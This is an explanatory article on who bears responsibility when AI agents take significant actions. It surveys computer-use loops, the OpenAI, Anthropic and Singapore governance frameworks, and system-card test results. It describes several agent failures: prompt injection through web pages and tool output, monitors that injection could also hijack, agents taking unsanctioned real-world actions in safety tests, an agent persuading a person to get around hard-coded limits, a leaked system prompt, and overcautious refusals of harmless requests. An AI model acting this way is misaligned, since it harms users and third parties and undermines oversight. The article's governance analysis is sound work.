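# Developer responsibility for deploying AI agents that take significant actions

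## What changes when an AI system can act, and who is responsible for it

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal, choosing and carrying out the steps itself. The tools may be a web browser, a company database, an email account or a payment card. Most agents now on sale run on large language models, the same kind of model that powers a chatbot, but the software around the model executes its output instead of just displaying it for a person to read.

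The word "agent" has no sharp boundary. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its goals and environment are, the more it plans for itself, and the more directly it acts. A chatbot that suggests tactics to a human hacker ranks low on direct action, because nothing happens until the hacker does something. A system that plans and carries out the whole intrusion ranks high on all four measures.

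The person reading a chatbot's output catches many of the model's mistakes by not acting on them. Developers who deploy agents remove that person or keep them only at a few chosen points, so these developers take on responsibilities that a chatbot's maker could mostly leave to the people using it.

### One task, followed through the loop

The clearest case is computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary software by reading the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority points out in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that such an agent can do anything a person can do with a computer and browser, without a purpose-built connection to each service. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, its instructions for developers building on Claude models, gives the harmless example "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop." The task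 runs roughly like this.

1. The developer's program sends the request to the model, with a list of the actions available (17 in the current version, among them taking a screenshot, clicking and typing).
2. The model asks for a screenshot. The program captures the screen and sends back the image.
3. The model replies that it will open the web browser, and asks for a left click at a given point on the screen and then another screenshot. The program clicks, captures the new screen and returns it.
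4. The model reads the new screen and picks its next actions: click on the search field, type "pictures of cats", take a screenshot.
5. This repeats until the model replies without requesting an action, or until the program reaches its limit. Anthropic's sample code stops after ten rounds, and the developer can change that number.

The model only sends requests, and the developer's program carries them out on a machine that the developer controls. OpenAI describes the same exchange in its computer-use guide and warns that the label "completed" on a requested action means only that the model has finished writing the request. The developer's program still has to perform the action.

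Several safeguards fit between the model's request for an action and the point where the program carries it out. The program can refuse the action. It can add an approval step, where the agent must stop until a person agrees to the next action. It can keep an action log, which records what the agent did, with what access and on whose instruction, in enough detail for someone to reconstruct an incident. The developer can also run the whole loop in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching real systems. Because the model may request several actions at once, Anthropic tells developers to put any human confirmation before each action. A check made only once per round could come after a multistep operation has already gone through.

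The loop's design also creates a weakness, because the agent must read whatever is on the screen, including text that strangers wrote. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an agent reads and mistakes for an instruction. Anthropic trains its models to resist it, but concedes that Claude sometimes follows such commands even when they conflict with the developer's instructions. In a chatbot this usually produces a strange answer, but in this loop it can make the agent click something.

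### Why risk grows with autonomy

If an agent gets each step of a 50-step task right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, its chance of finishing without an error is about 60% (0.99^50). At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 95%. To finish 99% of such tasks without an error, the agent would need to get about 99.98% of steps right, which is roughly one error in 5,000 steps.

These rates are illustrations, and real agents don't fail in such a regular way. Toner and colleagues noted in 2024 that more steps mean more chances to fail, and gave a small demonstration. They asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. In earlier tries, it had once got the book right but the branch wrong, and once got both right. The agent is old and there were only a handful of trials, so we can't infer today's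 error rates from them.

The assumption of independence is the weak part of the calculation, and it can make the result too high or too low. A new screenshot after each action gives the agent a chance to notice and correct a bad click, so a run with an error may still end well. But Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and advises developers to instruct the model to verify every step. Uncaught errors can also grow. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little stock.

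The sum also doesn't cover failures in which every step works. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, an article on agents that exceed their instructions, describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. Mistakes in the set-up of some tasks had made the intended route difficult or impossible, and some agents looked for another, which greater accuracy at each step would not have prevented.

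Errors can also do more harm when a system acts, because a wrong payment, unlike a wrong sentence, has already happened by the time anyone reads about it. Significant actions are those that are hard to reverse, move money, create legal obligations or affect third parties. IMDA separates the likelihood of harm from its severity. It ties higher likelihood to greater autonomy and more steps, because an agent that devises its own procedure is less predictable than one that follows a written one. It ties greater severity to what the agent's tools and permissions let it do, and to how hard its actions are to undo. For example, an agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled on the wrong day, but it can't take back an email sent to outsiders.

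Autonomy alone is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. An agent with complete freedom inside a sandbox may do less damage than a closely scripted one with access to a bank account.

### Who controls what

At least four parties influence what an agent does or are affected by it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, uses a hypothetical example that shows how they differ. A user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

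| Party | What it controls | What it could have done about the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: the company that trains the underlying model | The model's abilities, its reliability, how well it follows instructions | Trained a model less prone to this mistake |
| Deployer: the developer or organisation that builds an agent on a model, gives it tools and access, and puts it to work | Tools, credentials, limits, approval steps, logs | Blocked purchases without explicit approval |
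| User: the person who sets the agent a task | The goal, and how much authority to delegate | Declined to hand over the power to buy |
| Third party: anyone affected who neither deployed the agent nor gave it a task | Its own systems and rules, if it has any | As the airline, required a human's consent to the sale |

Some third parties can step in, as the airline can by changing its checkout page, but someone whose records an agent deletes usually has no comparable chance.

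One company or person can fill several of these roles. A laboratory that trains a model and sells an agent built on it is both model developer and deployer. An individual who installs an agent on a laptop and gives it tasks is both deployer and user. Shavit and colleagues also describe a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's infrastructure, where OpenAI and the application's developer share the deployer's role.

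The balance of responsibility also depends on the setting. If an agent makes medical diagnoses in a hospital, they suggest, more responsibility may fall on the user, who is a doctor. If a company markets the same agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool, more should perhaps fall on the company. The difference seems to be whether the user can notice a mistake.

### Why the deployer's share grows

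The deployer of a chatbot adds little more than an interface, some standing instructions, and perhaps a choice of topics. Most of what can go wrong depends on the model, which someone else trained, and on what the reader does with its output. Once the system can act, the size of the possible harm depends on the deployer's choices. The cheesecake agent could buy a plane ticket because someone had connected it to a means of payment, set no price limit, and allowed it to buy without asking.

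Burgess (2026) gives this a theoretical basis in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*. He uses Promise Theory, a way of analysing cooperation between independent parties that can each make promises only about their own behaviour. The language model returns text, and the program around it decides whether to act on that text. The program does not have to accept the model's suggestion, however bad it is. Burgess concludes that the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for what it does.

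This describes the system accurately, as the loop above shows, but it goes too far as a rule for assigning responsibility. Burgess applies the same reasoning to end users, giving them final responsibility for having used the whole chain of services in the first place. By that logic, the cheesecake baker is responsible for the flight. The ability to refuse an action is of little use to people who can't see what they would be refusing. The deployer can refuse more effectively than the user, because every requested action passes through its program before being carried out. However, it knows less than the model developer about how often the model misreads instructions. The deployer can test for that, but a model developer that knows of a weakness and doesn't disclose it shares responsibility.

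The deployer's main decisions are about access and supervision. The standard principle for access is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. An agent that shops for ingredients needs a grocer's website and a small budget, but not a general-purpose card or the user's whole inbox. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that an agent's autonomy always starts from something a person hands over, such as credentials or tools, and that much of what looks like autonomy is the agent filling gaps that people left in its instructions. If he is right, vague instructions are more dangerous when the agent has broad access, because a wrong guess can do more damage.

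IMDA describes a range of supervision, from a person reviewing every action to an agent running freely, with someone possibly auditing it afterwards. In between, the agent stops only at significant steps, or only at critical ones such as a payment above a set amount. In one of its case studies, Dayos, which sells business automation software, chose different levels of supervision for different requests to its internal IT desk. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of tickets without an engineer, mostly simple ones like password resets, with audits every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This is the company's own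 account and gives no error rates, so it is evidence that a deployer can divide work this way, but not that the division is safe.

Approval steps have limits because people tire of prompts and come to trust a system that has usually been right, and because an agent can act much faster than a person can read.

### Duty, blame and liability

"Responsible" has at least three meanings in arguments about agents, and people often slide from one to another.

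Responsibility can mean duty, blame or liability. Duty exists before anything goes wrong. A deployer that gives a shopping agent an unlimited card has neglected a duty even if the agent never buys anything odd. Blame comes afterwards and depends on what a party knew or should have known, and what it could have done. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or face a penalty for it, and the law can place it on someone nobody blames. For instance, a contract may make a customer liable for whatever its agent does, however careful the customer was.

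Shavit and colleagues warn that when several parties could each have prevented a harm, each can blame the others, and in the worst case the one that pays could not reasonably have prevented it. They want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, because otherwise nobody has a reason to prevent the next one. Because this argument rests on incentives, it can favour holding liable whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if someone else behaved worse. They propose a list of baseline practices for each party, to try to settle in advance the duties against which blame can be judged.

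IMDA took a firmer line than OpenAI's researchers in the first version of its framework, which says that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee those agents remain accountable for what the agents do. The framework is guidance for organisations, however, and does not determine how courts will divide the cost. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, told Live Science that she doubts a company can escape responsibility by saying that the AI acted on its own, but this leaves open which company would pay. *Governing AI Agents* lists liability as an unresolved issue, with no settled framework for dividing it among the firms involved.

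In the meantime, responsibility in each of the cases below depends largely on three questions: who granted the agent the power it used, who could have foreseen the harm, and who could have stopped it or repaired it afterwards.

In the plane ticket case, the deployer built the ability to make purchases into the product, and the user accepted it. The user had no reason to expect a request about cake to lead to a flight purchase. The deployer may not have expected that either, but it could easily have foreseen some kind of wrong purchase, which was reason enough to set a spending limit. The deployer could have stopped the sale with an approval step, and the airline could have repaired the damage with a refund, although it had done nothing wrong. Most of the answers therefore point to the deployer, but not all of them. They also depend on whether anyone kept an action log, which the story leaves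 out. Without one, the user can't show whether the agent misread the request, followed text on a web page, or did what an earlier instruction had allowed.

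## OpenAI's 2023 proposal for dividing duties among developer, deployer and user

In a December 2023 white paper, Shavit and colleagues wrote that systems like GPT-4 could then do only a limited range of real-world tasks. They proposed baseline practices for each party so that, after a harm, an investigator could identify whose lapse allowed it.

OpenAI distinguished this baseline from a "standard of care", the legal measure of what a reasonable party would have done, but hoped that courts, legislators and companies writing contracts might draw on it. It made no firm recommendation about how to divide accountability, and it warned that its seven practices would not be enough even for the systems of 2023. The practices do not cover protecting an agent from attackers who try to hijack it, which OpenAI expected to be a significant problem that would need its own practices.

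### The seven practices

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" recommends that either the deployer or the user check that an agent suits its task before it is used. The paper describes an early deployer that was building a GPT-4 agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud service. The deployer split the job into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and tested each part separately. Good results on the parts don't show that the agent can chain them together, and real use keeps producing situations that nobody tested. The paper notes that this difficulty has held back self-driving cars. It describes few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. Letting either party do the check also causes trouble, because a deployer can leave it to the user, while a user who buys a finished product will assume that the deployer has done it.

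Testing can't settle whether an agent is suitable for a task, so "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also proposes limiting what the agent may do. The user should have to authorise decisions such as a large, irreversible payment, and the deployer should give the user enough context to understand them. The deployer can also bar some actions outright, such as controlling weapons, or make the agent pause periodically until a person renews its permission. The paper acknowledges that users may approve actions too hastily. It also warns that an agent could get around hard-coded limits by emailing a person and persuading them to take an action it can't take itself. Network controls and sandboxes would help, but the paper expresses doubt that current sandboxes can contain highly capable agents.

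The proposal makes the model developer mainly responsible for an agent's default behaviour. Users don't want to state all their preferences just to get help with a cake, so the model needs sensible assumptions, for instance that users would rather not spend their money. It should also prefer the least disruptive way of reaching the goal, and ask when it is unsure what the user wants. But too many questions make an agent tiresome to use, and the answers may be private. The proposal does not settle who is responsible when a deployer builds an agent that the model developer never had in mind.

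Under the proposal, deployers should also make the agent's activity legible by showing users its reasoning and a ledger of its actions. A ledger slows the agent less than approval steps do, so it can cover more actions. But people read it only afterwards, so the actions it covers should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. The agent's reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because models don't always rely on the reasoning they write out, and an agent that has to justify itself afterwards is likely to make up an explanation. The reasoning can also run to thousands of words for each action.

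Few users have time to monitor an agent closely themselves, so the deployer or the user can set up a second AI system to do it. Using the same model as the monitor may at least double the computing cost of running the agent. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss things. A prompt injection that hijacks the agent could also hijack a monitor that reads the same text, and the harm would then go unnoticed. Shavit and colleagues foresaw that competing deployers might cut back on monitoring so they could charge less.

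Attributability means that someone can trace an agent's actions to the person behind it. Each running agent could have a unique identifier, like a business registration, that shows whom it acts for. A bank could then refuse to deal with an agent that has none. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* predicts that criminals will forge identifiers, and notes that the victim of a hacker's agent never gets the chance to ask for one. It doesn't say who would issue the identifiers, so this is the only practice on its list that isn't clearly assigned to anyone.

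The last practice is making sure that agents can be interrupted. The deployer should make sure that the user can stop the agent at any time, completely or for one kind of action, for example by withdrawing its payment credentials. The stop should also reach any other agents that the agent has started. Stopping halfway can cause problems. For example, an agent arranging a meeting of five people may have sent only two invitations. OpenAI suggests that the agent prepare a fallback beforehand, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen. In complicated tasks, carrying out the fallback might require another agent.

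The paper proposes that the deployer and the data centre operator be able to shut down an agent that is causing harm when the user can't or won't stop it. It suggests that both could bear some responsibility for serious, continuing harm that they could have halted. To step in, both would need to know roughly what their customers' agents are doing, which would somewhat reduce those customers' privacy.

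### What Anthropic and Singapore added

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) is narrower than OpenAI's proposal because it covers only one company's own agents. Its five principles are human control, transparency, alignment with users' expectations, privacy and security. The first two overlap with OpenAI's practices on approval and legibility. The main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default can read the files in its starting folder without asking but must ask before changing code or systems. It shows its plan as a checklist, and the user can interrupt or redirect it. Users can also give lasting permission for routine tasks, so their control depends partly on how much they approve in advance.

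Anthropic's main additions are privacy and security. It gives the example of an agent that learns of a confidential decision while helping one department and then mentions it to another. Its controls let users grant access to information once or permanently, and let administrators choose which outside services employees may connect. Anthropic also addresses the hijacking problem that OpenAI's researchers set aside. It uses classifiers, programs that flag suspicious input such as prompt injections, and sets security standards for tools in the directory it reviews.

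Anthropic is less able to deliver alignment with users' expectations than any of its other principles. An agent asked to organise some files may delete apparent duplicates and rebuild the whole folder structure. Anthropic concedes that reliable measures of whether an agent's values match its user's are hard to build, and says that human control and transparency will matter even more until such measures exist.

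Anthropic's framework does not cover identifying agents to strangers or divide duties among developer, deployer and user. It also does not bind Anthropic, which writes that it "aims to adhere" to the principles and plans to revise them. The company names no auditor, measurable threshold or consequence for falling short.

IMDA's government framework addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its four parts cover limiting risks at the start, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly. IMDA published it in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

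OpenAI's proposal divides duties among three main parties. IMDA now distinguishes six: model developers, platform providers, makers of tools, makers of agent systems, deployers and end users. It also divides the work inside the deploying organisation. Leaders decide which uses and data to allow, product teams test and monitor the agent, security teams look for weaknesses, and the employees who use it report faults. This division is more useful to a company than "either the deployer or the user" because it assigns most duties to a named team. Where contracts with suppliers leave gaps in who must do what, IMDA tells the deployer to reconsider whether it can accept the risk.

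IMDA also makes the deployer responsible for attributability, at least within an organisation. The deployer should give each agent its own verifiable identity, link that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and keep all identities in a central register. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. IMDA acknowledges that existing identity systems don't work well when one agent acts for several people with different permissions, or starts agents of its own. An unconnected website also can't use a company's internal register to identify whose agent is visiting.

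IMDA prefers limits enforced by software to instructions for the model, so a deployer should block a tool outright instead of telling the agent not to use it. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, described to IMDA a payroll agent built this way. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that caps the bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside the credential's terms, and the agent never sees salaries or account numbers. This description comes from the company itself, but the design would hold even if the agent misread its task.

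For the approval steps that remain, IMDA tells organisations to check the reviewers. Organisations should track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the agent is good, so a sample of approvals should be checked independently. If the reviewer can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

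Singapore's agencies and Google also tested computer-use agents for possible government work. The testers checked whether an agent that helped citizens apply for social assistance would leave out personal details that the application did not need, and in a significant number of cases it included them. The logs showed that the agent sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes acted as if it had to use everything it received. In another trial, an agent that was safety-testing chatbots sometimes followed malicious instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses. The trials illustrate the end-to-end testing that Shavit and colleagues recommended and how logs can help explain a failure, though IMDA's summary gives no failure rates.

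Singapore's framework is not binding either. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch statement from Singapore's digital ministry, presents it as guidance. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, a legal summary, describes compliance as voluntary but adds that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The usage policies that customers accept when they sign up bind them more tightly.

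### Whether developers adopted the practices

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains many facts relevant to OpenAI's list, though it was not designed to test that list. The 30 products it covers, chosen from 95 candidates, are 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business work. Each product had to carry out at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable for general purposes, and either widely searched for or made by a prominent company.

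For each product, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public documents, as of 31 December 2025, and a second person reviewed every entry. They did not test how the agents behave. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

The table pairs some of their counts with the most closely matching practices. Default behaviour and monitoring by a second AI system have no close counterpart.

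| Practice in the white paper | What the documents for the 30 agents show |
|---|---|
| Judging suitability | 4 have a system card (a published report on tests and risks) for the agent itself; 25 disclose no internal safety results; 3 document testing by outsiders |
| Limits and approval | 9 document a sandbox or similar isolation; 3 command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing files; 4 browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as payments |
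| Legible activity | 10 show detailed traces of actions and reasoning; 6 show only summarised reasoning |
| Attributability | 7 publish stable identifiers that websites can check; 6 present themselves as ordinary browser traffic; 1 signs its web requests cryptographically |
| Ability to interrupt | 20 document a way to pause or stop; 4 run autonomously with no documented way to stop them |

Stop controls are the most widely documented, which is unsurprising because customers want them and they are cheap to provide. Published safety tests and reliable identifiers are rare. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (eight for each agent). The share of missing fields was highest for business platforms, at 66%, and lowest for chat products, at 44%.

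Fifteen of the 30 agents come from developers that refer to a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That figure overstates how much anyone has published about the agents, because a developer can have a company-wide policy without publishing any test of a particular product with its tools and permissions. Staufer and colleagues stress that much of the risk arises from the combination of product, tools and permissions.

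The counts are also limited evidence of what companies do. An empty field means the researchers found nothing public, but a company may test its agent privately or share results with customers under contract. The researchers read documents only in English and Mandarin. Their cut-off falls before Singapore published its framework, so the Index can't show whether the framework had any effect. A documented stop button also doesn't show that OpenAI's paper persuaded anyone, because many developers would have built one anyway.

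### Whether companies can write their own standard

An obvious objection to these lists is that the companies they would govern wrote them. Shavit and colleagues worked at OpenAI, and Anthropic wrote its own principles. Singapore's government wrote its framework, but the acknowledgements name Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, which all sell agents in the Index, among the organisations that gave feedback or shared their experience. OpenAI and Anthropic are not named there.

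The white paper gives the objection some support, because it assigns work to the deployer under almost every practice and comparatively little to the model developer. It avoids technical advice on building models on the grounds that methods change quickly and no developer can yet guarantee how a model will behave in someone else's product. This is a fair description of the technology, but it could equally support a duty for developers to disclose a model's weaknesses to deployers. The paper also leaves open which tests model developers, including OpenAI, should carry out.

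The division of duties also matters commercially because OpenAI sells AgentKit, a set of tools that other companies use to build agents. Staufer and colleagues found that such platforms generally offer safeguards as optional modules and publish little about built-in protection. If the deployer owes most of the duties, much of the burden falls on OpenAI's customers, although OpenAI may share the deployer's role under the white paper's definitions.

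A published list gives outsiders a standard for judging companies, including those that wrote it. OpenAI's researchers recommended approval for risky actions and a way to trace agents. According to the Index, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks before checkout and is the only product it covers that signs its requests. Perplexity's browser agent Comet carries on without such approval once a user has started it, and the Index's researchers found no safety evaluation specific to it. A critic can therefore name the published practice Comet departs from, though Perplexity can answer that it never agreed to OpenAI's list.

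Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields. This may mean that companies that publish principles take them seriously, or that they publish principles they already meet. We can't tell which from the Index.

The reply works better for some practices than for others. Anyone with an account can check whether a user is able to stop an agent, and a website owner can check whether an agent identifies itself. But the instruction to "thoroughly assess" whether the agent suits the task sets no standard for passing, and outsiders have no internal safety results to assess for 25 of the 30 agents. Shavit and colleagues predicted that competition would push companies to adopt agents without proper vetting, and a voluntary list does little to reduce that pressure. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that policymakers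 may need to require disclosure in a standard form.

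## Computer-use products: what the maker builds in and what it leaves to the deployer

Companies sell computer use in two forms, and the developer's duties differ between them. In a finished product, the model developer is also the deployer, so it supplies the agent's browser and decides when the agent must ask the user for approval. Customers who use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, get the model and build most of the rest themselves. OpenAI has sold both forms and has published test results for most of its safeguards.

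### From a demonstration to a standard feature

Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 as a beta feature for developers. It supplied a demonstration that ran in a container, an isolated software environment, and showed the model's desktop in a browser window. Simon Willison, a programmer who tried it, noted that both the documentation and the demonstration's instructions carried a large red caution notice. Anthropic's documentation at the time, *Computer use (beta)*, advised developers to run the agent in a dedicated container or virtual machine (a simulated computer) with minimal privileges, keep sensitive data such as login details away from it, limit it to a list of allowed websites, and have a person confirm important decisions. Two years later, Anthropic still recommends the same four precautions.

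OpenAI released a product before it gave developers access to the model. Operator launched on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for a small group of users, who could ask it to order groceries or book a table and watch it work in its own web browser. In March 2025 OpenAI opened the underlying model to selected developers through the API. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser control with research and coding tools inside ChatGPT.

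Google has replaced its computer-use models quickly. It previewed a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, in October 2025. By June 2026 it had built computer use into a general-purpose model, according to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*. Browserless, a company that runs browsers for other companies' software, notes that Google shut down the 2.5 model on 28 July 2026 and now recommends Gemini 3.8 Flash for computer use.

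The newer versions are mainstream products. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that OpenAI promoted its September flagship partly for its computer control. Anthropic's current version dates from August 2026 and is out of beta on its own API and on Google's cloud, but not on Amazon's or Microsoft's.

### The safeguards in Operator

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) is still useful because it explains each safeguard and describes how OpenAI tested most of them. Its figures, however, are for a product that OpenAI has since replaced.

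OpenAI sorted both tasks (what the user wants) and actions (the steps towards it) by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Buying shoes is an acceptable task, and searching for them is a harmless action, but the purchase itself needs the user's agreement. OpenAI barred a few tasks, such as buying or selling stocks. It also planned for users who ask for something harmful, models that make mistakes, and websites that try to manipulate the agent.

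**Refusals.** OpenAI trained Operator to refuse harmful tasks and blocked it from some websites. On an internal test of harms specific to agents, such as buying illegal goods, Operator refused 97% of the time. OpenAI also trained it to refuse some legitimate but risky tasks, including bank transactions, and it did so in 94% of cases on a machine-generated test set. This caution also led Operator to refuse harmless requests. On a standard test, it answered them only 55% of the time, against 90% for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI built it from.

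**Confirmations.** OpenAI ran the agent without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday use, such as shopping and managing email. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, 8 of which a user could reverse within minutes. The other 5 were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI then had the model ask the user before finalising anything that affects the outside world. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

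Some of this behaviour came from written instructions that OpenAI gave Operator at the start of each session. A security researcher obtained them in January 2025, and Willison (2025) published extracts in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. OpenAI told the model to ask the user before the last step of any task with outside effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. These were instructions to the model, not the software-enforced limits that IMDA prefers.

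OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That is nearly the same as the rate at which Operator asked for confirmation, so OpenAI seems to have assumed that users who are asked will almost always spot the error. Evidence from coding agents shows that people who approve many requests don't review them that reliably. The misdated medication reminder is the kind of error that a user could easily approve without noticing.

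**Supervision.** On sensitive sites such as email, OpenAI's Operator had a "watch mode" that required the user to watch it work. Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page, and resumed when the user returned. OpenAI gave no figure for how much harm this prevented.

**Monitoring for prompt injection.** OpenAI collected 31 scenarios that had fooled some earlier version of the model. With no mitigations, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Written instructions alone reduced this to 47%, and the final model, which was also trained against such attacks, was susceptible in 23%. These percentages overstate the danger of an ordinary web page because OpenAI chose scenarios already known to work. They also exclude the rest of the product, including a separate monitor. OpenAI's reviewers judged only one of the cases that still fooled the final model truly concerning, and the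 monitor caught it.

The monitor was a second AI system that watched the screen and paused Operator when it suspected an injection. Out of 77 attempts from OpenAI's red-teaming sessions, in which testers try to break a system, it missed one, which Operator resisted anyway. It also raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. OpenAI wrote that after one session it had raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. A maker can therefore repair a defence quickly for all its users at once. But 79% may be the better guide to how the monitor would do against attacks that were new to it.

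OpenAI asked its outside testers to avoid causing real harm, so they worked partly with mock websites and emails. The company conceded that their findings might not capture the worst case.

Four months later OpenAI (2025) repeated the tests on a version of Operator based on its newer o3 model. The new version asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, and in all the financial transactions. Needless refusals on agent tasks fell from 30% to 13%. Susceptibility to prompt injection went from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one scenario out of 31, too small to count as progress.

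### What the 2026 figures add

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) scores models on user confirmations during computer use. GPT-5.6 Sol, then the flagship, scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for confirmations in general. If the score means what it did for Operator, the model failed to ask in about one in 14 of the general cases. GPT-5.2, several versions earlier, had scored 0.94 in the same general category. Better models have not closed this gap, so a deployer that needs a confirmation every time has to enforce it in software.

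The card also reports a test of behavior that confirmations don't cover. OpenAI planted a user's changes and data in a working environment and checked whether the model could finish its task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for leaving them alone, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88, and both scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. In OpenAI's separate coding tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, although the rates remained low.

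Prompt injection is direct when the attacker writes to the model in the conversation and indirect when the attack comes through a web page or email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported few failures on direct attacks in OpenAI's tests and more when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

NeuralTrust, a security vendor, quoted two of the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect 1.000 against attacks through connectors, which are ready-made links to other services, and 0.910 against attacks through function calls, which developers use to attach their own tools. A deployer's own work starts with function calls, so the lower score applies to people who build agents on the API. But the two tests may not have been equally hard, and NeuralTrust has a commercial interest in persuading developers that they need more protection.

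OpenAI reported higher scores in October in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. The second figure isn't directly comparable with Operator's 23% attack success rate, because OpenAI chose Operator's 31 scenarios for having worked before. GPT-6 Sol also already has a successor. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and its developer guide now uses GPT-6.2 models in several examples.

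### Building the same thing through an API

When OpenAI opened Operator's model to developers in March 2025, it explained why the API was riskier than the product. Developers can rewrite the standing instructions, which makes it easier to get around the model's refusals. The agent may control a whole computer instead of a browser, so a successful prompt injection can do more damage. Spammers or fraudsters can also automate at greater volume. The model was also unreliable outside the browser, completing only 38.1% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of work on real operating systems.

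OpenAI carried over some of Operator's protections. It passed on warnings about suspected injections and sensitive sites, supplied a sample container and extended its own monitoring for misuse. It did not list watch mode among the measures, which makes sense because watch mode needs a user at a screen, and only the deployer knows whether there is one.

OpenAI states in its current guide that the developer's application is responsible for the session, the permissions and the cleanup. It asks developers to use an isolated browser or virtual machine, list the permitted sites and actions, have the user confirm purchases and other consequential actions, and limit steps, time or cost. It counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it, so the agent should ask before typing, not just before submitting the form. In a companion guide to setting up the environment, OpenAI tells developers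 not to give the container access to their personal files or credentials.

OpenAI's sample programs show how narrow the permissions can be. In one, the agent must open the details of a parcel pickup. The program permits only screenshots and a left click on one control, blocks all other page requests and stops after six requests to the model. Just before clicking, it checks again that the control is where it should be, because the page may have changed since the program allowed the click. At the end it checks the page to see whether the details are open, instead of relying on the agent's report. A deployer can restrict an agent this tightly for one known form, but a general shopping assistant needs far more freedom.

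For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short scripts to operate the interface instead of requesting single clicks. One script can contain many actions, with loops and conditions, so a person asked to approve it would have to read code to know what they were agreeing to. Control therefore depends largely on the environment where the script runs, and OpenAI leaves it to the developer's software to enforce execution limits and permission rules there.

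Anthropic builds in more detection. Its classifiers scan what the computer-use tools return, and when they flag a possible injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user or developer. Anthropic says this check may not suit some uses, such as agents that run without a person present, and developers can ask its support staff to switch it off. Because nobody is watching those agents, a deployer that turns off the classifiers needs stronger limits elsewhere. Anthropic also requires developers to tell end users about the risks and get their consent before enabling computer use.

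Anthropic advises keeping login details away from the model, but this is the hardest precaution to follow because many useful tasks involve an account. Anthropic also explains how to supply a username and password when a task needs them, and warns that working inside logged-in applications raises the risk from prompt injection. The deployer can ease this conflict by applying the principle of least privilege and giving the agent its own account with few rights.

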